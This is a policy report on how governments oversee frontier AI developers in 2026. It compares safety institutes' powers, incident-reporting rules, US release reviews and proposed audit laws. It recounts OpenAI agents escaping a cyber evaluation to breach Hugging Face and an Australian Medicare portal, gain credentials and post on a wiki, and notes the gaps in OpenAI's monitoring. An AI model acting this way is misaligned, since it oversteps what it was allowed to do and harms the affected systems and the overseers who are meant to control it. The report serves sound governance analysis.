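Internal use is probably the largest gap, because institutes mostly test models that developers plan to release. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company did not intend to release. An institute that tests only planned releases would not have tested that model.

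Tests of OpenAI's products could also have been misleading. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The agents in the July evaluation had run without those protections. A tester using the public version might have correctly reported that such behaviour was very rare.

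OpenAI's reasoning monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations in which its agents breached Hugging Face. The company later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Outsiders know about this gap because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

The incident also exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's own security. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters and had reached stored cloud credentials. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights as part of its response. Testing a released model would not have revealed these weaknesses or OpenAI's response.

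Even with this much detail, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI broke its safety framework. In the framework, OpenAI promises safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold, and it had not yet placed any model at that threshold for cybersecurity. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the promise may well not have applied to it. To check, an inspector would need to see OpenAI's threshold determination for the research model, if the company made one.

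Legal duties may not cover every promise in a framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, lists investigations of serious incidents among the possible sources for its risk assessments. An institute that never receives those investigations lacks evidence that OpenAI may use to assess risk.

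### Legal powers compared

The table compares UK AISI and CAISI with the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator, and with South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

| Power | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | No | No | Yes | None known |
| Obtain a model | Only with consent | Only with consent | Yes, including source code | None known |
| Interview staff | Only with consent | Only with consent | No express power, but it can open a structured dialogue | None known |
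| Publish findings | Yes, subject to confidentiality | Mostly paused since June 2026 | Had published nothing by early September 2026 | Unknown |
| Fine a developer | No | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None known |
| Delay a release | No | No | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None known |

The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* notes that CAISI has no subpoena power and no way to compel disclosure. When the article appeared in May, a company that found a dangerous ability in its model could legally have released the model without submitting it to CAISI. CAISI's main leverage was that refusing to submit a model would look bad and might encourage Congress to legislate. The US government has other tools, such as the export controls it used in June, but they do not belong to CAISI.

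Britain has regulators with legal powers, but they mostly act after a product is on the market. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked Kanishka Narayan which British regulators could block an AI system because of risks in its design or development. The main example that came to mind was a law setting conditions on automated decision-making, according to the committee's transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said most other regulation checks compliance after release, and that UK AISI assesses models beforehand.

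The British body that sees models early cannot compel developers to do anything, and the regulators that have this power usually get involved later. Those regulators enforce laws on matters such as privacy, equality and online safety. A developer could obey all of these laws and still skip a test that its safety framework requires.

South Korea also separates testing from enforcement. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the science ministry, not the institute, the power to investigate and fine companies.

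The EU AI Office can both evaluate a model and demand documentation about it. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The European Commission says its enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. The regulation on how the Office obtains models for evaluation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August.

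That autumn, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents involving their agents, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient (Euronews, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). If UK AISI or CAISI found a company's documents insufficient, by contrast, it could ask for more but could not compel the company to provide it.

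The EU's powers have limits too. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Staffing is another constraint. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff but cannot require companies to hand over documents.

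### Knowledge by favour

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learns things about companies that its tests alone would not reveal. It says its collaborations with them give it "privileged access to their development approaches". That phrase could cover anything from a slide presentation to internal test results. In the 2025 safeguard tests, the access evidently included some internal documents.

Some of the institute's senior staff have also worked at the companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with this background know which questions to ask and may notice when an answer is incomplete. But their knowledge of a company goes out of date, and they probably still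 owe former employers some confidentiality.

An inspector's great advantage is being able to choose what to look at. Suppose a developer has 20 records of safety decisions, two of which show a missed step. An inspector who picks five at random has a 45% chance of seeing at least one of those two, and one who picks ten has a 76% chance. If the developer chooses, the chance could be zero, even if every record it hands over is genuine.

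An inspector such as the EU AI Office can also fine a company that ignores its questions or gives misleading answers. A company that misled UK AISI in a meeting would risk losing the institute's trust, but the institute could not punish it.

An institute may also learn things it is not free to publish. If a company mentions in confidence that it ran a required test late, for example, that information helps officials but no one else who relies on the framework unless the institute can make it public.

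House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked OpenAI for information about the July incident, but their request was not enough to obtain the logs. OpenAI replied on 2 September without including them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), Congress had sent 23 questions and received a partial answer. Casar called the refusal deeply concerning.

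OpenAI published a long technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. The public learned far more from these accounts than most companies reveal about a security failure, but OpenAI still decided what to withhold from Congress.

One advantage of informal contact over inspection is that an engineer may explain a problem more frankly to a trusted colleague at an institute than to an inspector who could use the answer to justify a fine. A legal right to records could make some of these conversations more guarded, even if it did not replace them.

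Volunteering information also puts a company at a disadvantage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that companies that do so attract more scrutiny than those that do not. An institute that relies on what companies tell it may therefore know most about the failures of the most open ones, and could easily mistake other companies' silence for good conduct.

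### How governments learned of failures in 2026

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, its staff made the connection the next day, and the company announced its role on 21 July.

In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. But when the company opened a related security incident on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not understand the significance of this activity. They fixed some of the weaknesses, and the cyber evaluations resumed.

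A duty to notify the government might not have helped in May, because the people who would have sent the notice had not recognised the problem. Regular access to incident logs might have helped more, if an outside expert had spotted the pattern.

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident under US state law at all. Arnold and Llerena examined laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as physical injury. The fourth has three conditions:

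- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
- Its conduct demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face incident arguably met the second condition, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill and did not intend the agents to attack a real company. It was less clear in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena thought the third condition was the hardest to meet, because the incident caused little financial damage and no injuries.

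They object that a company may need to investigate before it can tell whether the conditions apply, even though reporting is meant to produce that kind of information. They would require reports on a wider range of events but allow more time for less urgent ones and keep sensitive details confidential. This seems a sensible way to limit the burden, but companies would still have to decide which of many odd model behaviours to report.

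CAISI might not learn much from a mandatory state report. Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require these reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. Some of these laws also restrict states from sharing what they learn from assessments of how companies use models internally.

In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that the company's leaders knew about the posts weeks before the public did. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as an example of misalignment, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. OpenAI signed the EU code of practice, but the wiki posts do not clearly fall under its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches or its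 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced voluntary rules for disclosing such cases and published six reports. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out the rules, also covers tracking and investigation. The rules should give governments more information, but OpenAI can change them whenever it wants.

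Legal duties have not always produced formal reports either. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew about another incident, RubyGems, and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

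On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach about three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct the events after the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
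|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old runs | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

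A reporting deadline could have shortened the four weeks or more that OpenAI took to send the email after documenting the breach, and a designated government contact could have shortened the nine days after that. Neither would have helped during the weeks when OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach.

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Katy Gallagher, the government services minister, said that even after the email, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. It began an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had not detected the intrusion themselves.

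UK AISI ran the tests in which agents misbehaved that July, so it had the records. It could count the unsanctioned actions and publish the figures without asking a company for its logs.

Britain's rules on reporting incidents inside companies were unclear even to the MP leading parliamentary scrutiny of the subject. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter dated 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether he considered them adequate. In February, when Baroness Chakrabarti asked about mandatory conditions for deploying AI, Narayan could not say whether existing rules required companies to disclose information before deployment.

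Onwurah also asked how confident the government was that developers' pre-deployment safety evaluations were robust enough. UK AISI could help answer that for the models it had tested. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for deployment, and it did the damage during one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

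## The 2026 US release reviews

CAISI cannot delay a release, but other parts of the US government restricted two companies' models in June 2026. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a few customers at first. These officials had enough influence to ask whether each company had followed its own safety framework, but there is no public sign that they did.

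### Section 3 of the executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It deals largely with defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3 concerns new AI models and gave a group of agencies until 1 August to set up a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered, after consulting White House officials and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this leaves the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

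The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave officials two days would still be within the terms of the order.

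Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This does not ban such requirements. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so an agency with separate authority over a model can still use that authority.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, notes that a voluntary scheme could fall short if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Their answers could help someone check whether they follow their safety frameworks, but the order does not assign that task to any agency.

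Section 3 does not name CAISI, but it requires the lead agencies to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the order as building on Commerce's voluntary testing arrangements and adding a layer of classified evaluation by security agencies. CAISI has no assigned task in that layer.

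### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, it received a directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

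The government did not publish the directive, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. This was the one Amazon's researchers had found.

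According to Anthropic, US officials had already had a chance to look for such weaknesses. It said that in the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not say how many of those hours the US government contributed or which agencies took part.

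In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) writes that Anthropic claimed officials had assured it that the model was safe. The Anthropic statement that the commentary cites describes joint testing but no assurances. Officials who looked for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one had not necessarily approved the release.

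Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. It calls this a safety margin, and argues in the model's defence that Amazon's technique got it to do routine defensive security work, which falls inside the margin.

If that is right, the researchers got past a filter without reaching the abilities it was meant to restrict. The argument is persuasive, but the government has not published its own reasoning, so readers have only one side of a technical dispute.

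Anthropic also objected to the standard, writing that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. UK AISI's record supports this, because by December 2025 its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious, in every system they attacked.

The legal basis was uncertain too. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls these rules a strained fit, partly because a model's future outputs don't exist yet and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to them is not a release. Commerce might have tried to control the models themselves, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category covering model weights.

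Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 26 June, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter to the company, cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter against Amazon's technique, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

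Anthropic also promised "designated government partners" earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It committed to notifying officials of significant jailbreaks and assigning technical staff to work with government testers. These commitments should improve tests of safeguards, but they would not show officials how Anthropic reached its internal decisions. Anthropic did not promise that CAISI would be among the designated partners.

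### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, one for science and technology policy and the other headed by the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to offer the unreleased GPT-5.6 to only a few partners at first, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

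OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it began a preview for around 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies' participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared their participation with the government. The difference matters because the government would control who gets the model if it approved the companies, but might not if it was only told who they were.

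CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to the source for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that the company made many changes during the talks.

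Those changes don't establish that OpenAI had fallen short of its framework, because officials may have wanted more protection than the framework requires. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6's safeguards sufficient, and the American officials have not publicly disagreed.

### A framework that remains secret

The voluntary framework was not due until August, so neither June intervention tested the finished scheme. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

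Some companies did get a preview of the framework, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the government to publish the text. A large company that has read the rules can prepare its next model to satisfy them, which gives it an advantage over smaller competitors that have to guess. Without the text, outsiders also have to guess what a successful review means.

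Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were participating and what legal authority the scheme rested on. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Its *Complaint* (2026) names defendants including the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls and the two White House offices that had approached OpenAI.

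By mid-September, the government had handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) read them and found, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that they disclosed very little. The two sides reached an agreement, later reported by The Information, but in early November the National Cyber Director's office still declined to produce key documents. No release of those documents has been reported since.

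### What officials judged, and against what

The table compares the reviews with what a check on adherence would involve.

| Review | What officials looked at | Standard | Who judged | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 before its June launch | Resistance of the safeguards to attack | Unknown | Unnamed US agencies, alongside UK AISI and private testers | Anthropic's account; UK AISI's interim results |
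| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | A way round Fable 5's safeguards | Unknown | Commerce Department | Anthropic's account |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, late June | The safeguards, old and new; Anthropic's cooperation | Unknown | Commerce Department, with tests by CAISI | Anthropic's account; reports of Lutnick's letter |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Security concerns about a wide release | Unknown | White House offices and senior officials, with tests by CAISI | OpenAI's statements; press reports |
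| Models under the August framework | Cyber capability | Classified | Director of the NSA | None known |
| A check on adherence, for comparison | What the developer did | The developer's framework, in the version then in force | Someone with access to the company's records | Findings with reasons |

None of the government reviews is known to have used a developer's framework as its standard. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it could not substitute for a framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so a "covered" designation could not contradict a threshold determination made under that policy.

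OpenAI's framework overlaps more with the order, because it has a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the NSA designated a model as covered after OpenAI had placed it below Critical, they wouldn't necessarily disagree about the model, because the NSA's threshold might be lower. Only someone cleared to see the classified threshold could compare the two thresholds. The designation would also concern what the model can do, and a developer can judge that correctly and still fail to apply the safeguards it promised.

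A government review and a check on whether a developer follows its safety framework can easily have opposite results. Anthropic lost the use of two models, although no one publicly alleged that it had broken its own policy. A developer could also do well in a review of its cyber safeguards despite skipping a biological weapons test that its framework requires.

Officials might still come across a breach, for example by asking a developer for the red-teaming results its framework calls for and learning that it has none. There is no public report of this happening in 2026, though the companies and the government would both have reasons not to disclose it.

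### CAISI's informal role

CAISI is the only US body publicly identified as testing in both cases, although section 3 does not mention it. It examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and it tested GPT-5.6 before the public release. The decisions came from the Commerce Department, which imposed and lifted the export controls, and from White House offices, which asked for the limited preview.

CAISI's experience could make it useful to the agencies running the new scheme, and its parent department still has to be consulted. But the order also allows the lead agencies to rely on the NSA's testers and leave CAISI out. In June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the halt to CAISI's public reports had intensified a debate in Washington about who should assess advanced models.

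The halt also makes CAISI's influence hard to judge. Anthropic reported CAISI's opinion on Fable 5, and an anonymous account described CAISI's work on GPT-5.6, but neither shows whether the tests changed an official's mind.

### Voluntary testing or licensing

The administration says that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. After Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to the order's language on licensing and said that all testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary. According to Fortune, however, OpenAI itself had said that it received a green light from the government's leadership.

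Critics of different political persuasions think the scheme is voluntary only in name. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. OpenAI agreed to a request to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, and Conner sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every later release. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so the request changed what the company did.

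Conner repeated the charge in October for the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which may have lost early access to some models in September because of a White House request.

On the right, a commentator for the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued when Trump signed the order that it would in practice create an involuntary preapproval regime. By 26 June, the commentator considered that prediction confirmed. Londoño calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is in some ways worse than a formal one. The Cato Institute also dislikes formal approval regimes, but Londoño argues that under one set up by Congress, officials would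 have to give public reasons and companies could appeal.

The order offers little help with an appeal because, under its final section, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Such clauses are standard, and a company could still sue under other laws. According to an analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. An informal request is harder to challenge because a company that agrees to it has not been forced to do anything.

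Londoño also argues that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence for that because, if Anthropic's account is right, the company let officials test the safeguards before launch and still had to withdraw the model. The case does show that cooperating with testers did not protect a company from a sudden restriction, which gives developers less reason to treat a successful test as final.

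Some observers suspected that the export controls had little to do with Fable 5. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, and one view in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* was that officials were using regulation to hurt a company they disliked. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 count somewhat against this, since OpenAI had no similar dispute with the government. But the government sent OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order afterwards. Without access to the directive or a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether this difference was due to the models, the timing or the politics.

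Some of the administration's critics support government involvement in model releases. Conner accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats the classified benchmark as a sound foundation for mandatory review and criticises the order for not requiring such review.

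### The proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, would keep the order's basic design but add an independent check. In the organisation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director can both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. If the standard is poor or the NSA applies it badly, nobody outside the agency can catch the mistake.

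Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

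The proposal also asks NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The order sets no such criteria, so a company that does not get early access cannot tell whether it was unqualified or out of favour. In Conner's hypothetical example of abuse, officials secretly approve one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

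Adding an assessor would take time, which is scarce if the government has a model for at most 30 days. Liu considers the delay manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. Those contracts also limit their independence. A centre that relies on the department for funding may find it much harder to contradict the NSA, which is part of the department, than to contradict a developer.

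Outside assessors could make a cyber designation more credible, especially if they could publish even a short statement of their conclusions. Under Liu's proposal, though, they would check the government's assessment of a model. They would need a different assignment, and access to the developer's records, to check whether the company had followed its own framework.

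## US bills that would give CAISI a compliance role

Two U.S. House proposals from mid-2026 would have outsiders check whether AI developers follow their own frameworks. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July, they and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft.

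The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so skipping a promised step would break federal law as well as company policy. Under the June draft, CAISI would license private checkers and receive their reports. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI and would give similar duties to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security.

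### CAISI as licensor in the June draft

The June draft would establish CAISI by statute and give it 27 duties, most of them close to what it already does, such as testing models and writing voluntary guidelines. The main addition is a licensing system for independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would check developers. The system would cover developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

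To get a licence, an organization would submit a plan for auditing compliance, judging frameworks and following up on failures. CAISI would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

Each large developer would hire a licensed organization within a year of the law's enactment, and the audits would recur every six months. The organization would check whether the developer was obeying the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. It would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, so a developer could follow a weak framework fully and still get a bad report. The draft defines "good enough" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion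 in property damage, in one of several listed ways.

The developer would have to give the outside checkers unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. They could then examine most of the promises in Anthropic's policy that model tests cannot check, such as those about approvals, deadlines and the handling of staff complaints.

The checkers would send their report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive it. CAISI could ask for the supporting papers, order an extra audit to verify compliance, and refer a case to the US attorney general. CAISI could also suspend or revoke a checker's licence, but it could not fine a developer or delay a release.

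The draft has some weaknesses that would be fairly easy to fix. One clause bars any government from regulating a company's activity using information that the company gave CAISI under CAISI's listed duties. The clause was probably meant to protect voluntary testing. But reviewing audits is one of the listed duties, so a developer's lawyers could argue that the government may not use what the developer told CAISI in response to an audit.

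CAISI's statutory role, the framework duty and the audits would all expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The first audits could come as late as the end of the first year, which would leave about two years of checking. During that first year, CAISI would have to write the licensing rules and approve at least one organization so that developers had an auditor to hire.

### Who receives the audit under the FRONTIER Act

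The FRONTIER Act separates checking compliance with a framework from judging whether the framework is adequate. Every year, a "large" developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with its framework. A developer is large if it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The auditor needs relevant expertise but not a licence, and may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make payment depend on the result.

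A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain a verification organization licensed by the under secretary. The organization reports at least every six months, mainly on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, explained the tiers by saying that not every developer should face the same regulation (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

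The developer receives the annual compliance audit first. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the under secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who has opted in. Another clause requires a developer that redacts a publication to also send the under secretary the unredacted version. The under secretary should therefore receive the whole report, while the attorney general can request only the redacted copy.

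Neither official has an express right to the annual auditor's working papers, but both can demand the unredacted six-monthly assessments of very large developers and the material behind them. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment of these developers at any time. The bill gives the under secretary no general power to search a company's files or question its staff.

The under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. These requirements could do more for compliance than the audits, because a promise of "significant effort" is hard to audit. The June draft would allow but not require the commerce secretary to write rules on thresholds and methods.

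Neither text stops a developer from changing its framework. The developer would have to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, but it could drop an inconvenient test shortly before the test was due, leaving the auditor little to object to.

### The emergency power

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary the power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not have to follow the advice.

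The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful disobedience could mean up to ten years in prison.

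Congress would receive a copy of any order and its basis within three days, and the secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department published neither its directive to Anthropic nor its reasons. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. They might still use export controls on other grounds, so the bill would not clearly rule out a repeat of the Fable 5 case.

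The June draft contains no comparable power.

### One skipped test under both bills

Suppose a very large developer promises in its framework to have experts test every major model for biological weapons ability before release. The team falls behind, and the company releases a model on 1 March without the test. It runs the test 40 days later and finds nothing alarming. Assume the law's duties are fully in force.

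| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who would probably notice | The licensed checkers, during ongoing verification | The annual auditor, or the licensed organization during its own assessment |
| Who would receive the finding | CAISI, and any state attorney general who has opted in | For the audit: the developer, then the under secretary, the US attorney general and opted-in state ones. For the assessment: the under secretary and developer at the same time, then the same attorneys general |
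| Largest fine | $1 million per violation, counted daily | The same |
| Who could sue | The US attorney general, or a state one who has opted in | The same |
| What the public would get | Periodic CAISI reports on combined findings | A summary and redacted copy of both reports |
| Protection for an employee who reported it | Yes | None in the bill |

Both texts require a developer to publish its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model, so readers who compared them with the framework might notice that one was missing. If the developer knowingly made a false claim that it had run the missing assessment, that would be a separate violation.

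An employee might report the skipped test sooner. The June draft protects staff who report violations of federal AI law to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a supervisor. A worker fired for reporting the test could get the job back with double the lost pay. The FRONTIER Act sets up a confidential channel for reporting serious incidents, but a skipped test does not obviously qualify as one, and the bill does not protect employees who use the channel.

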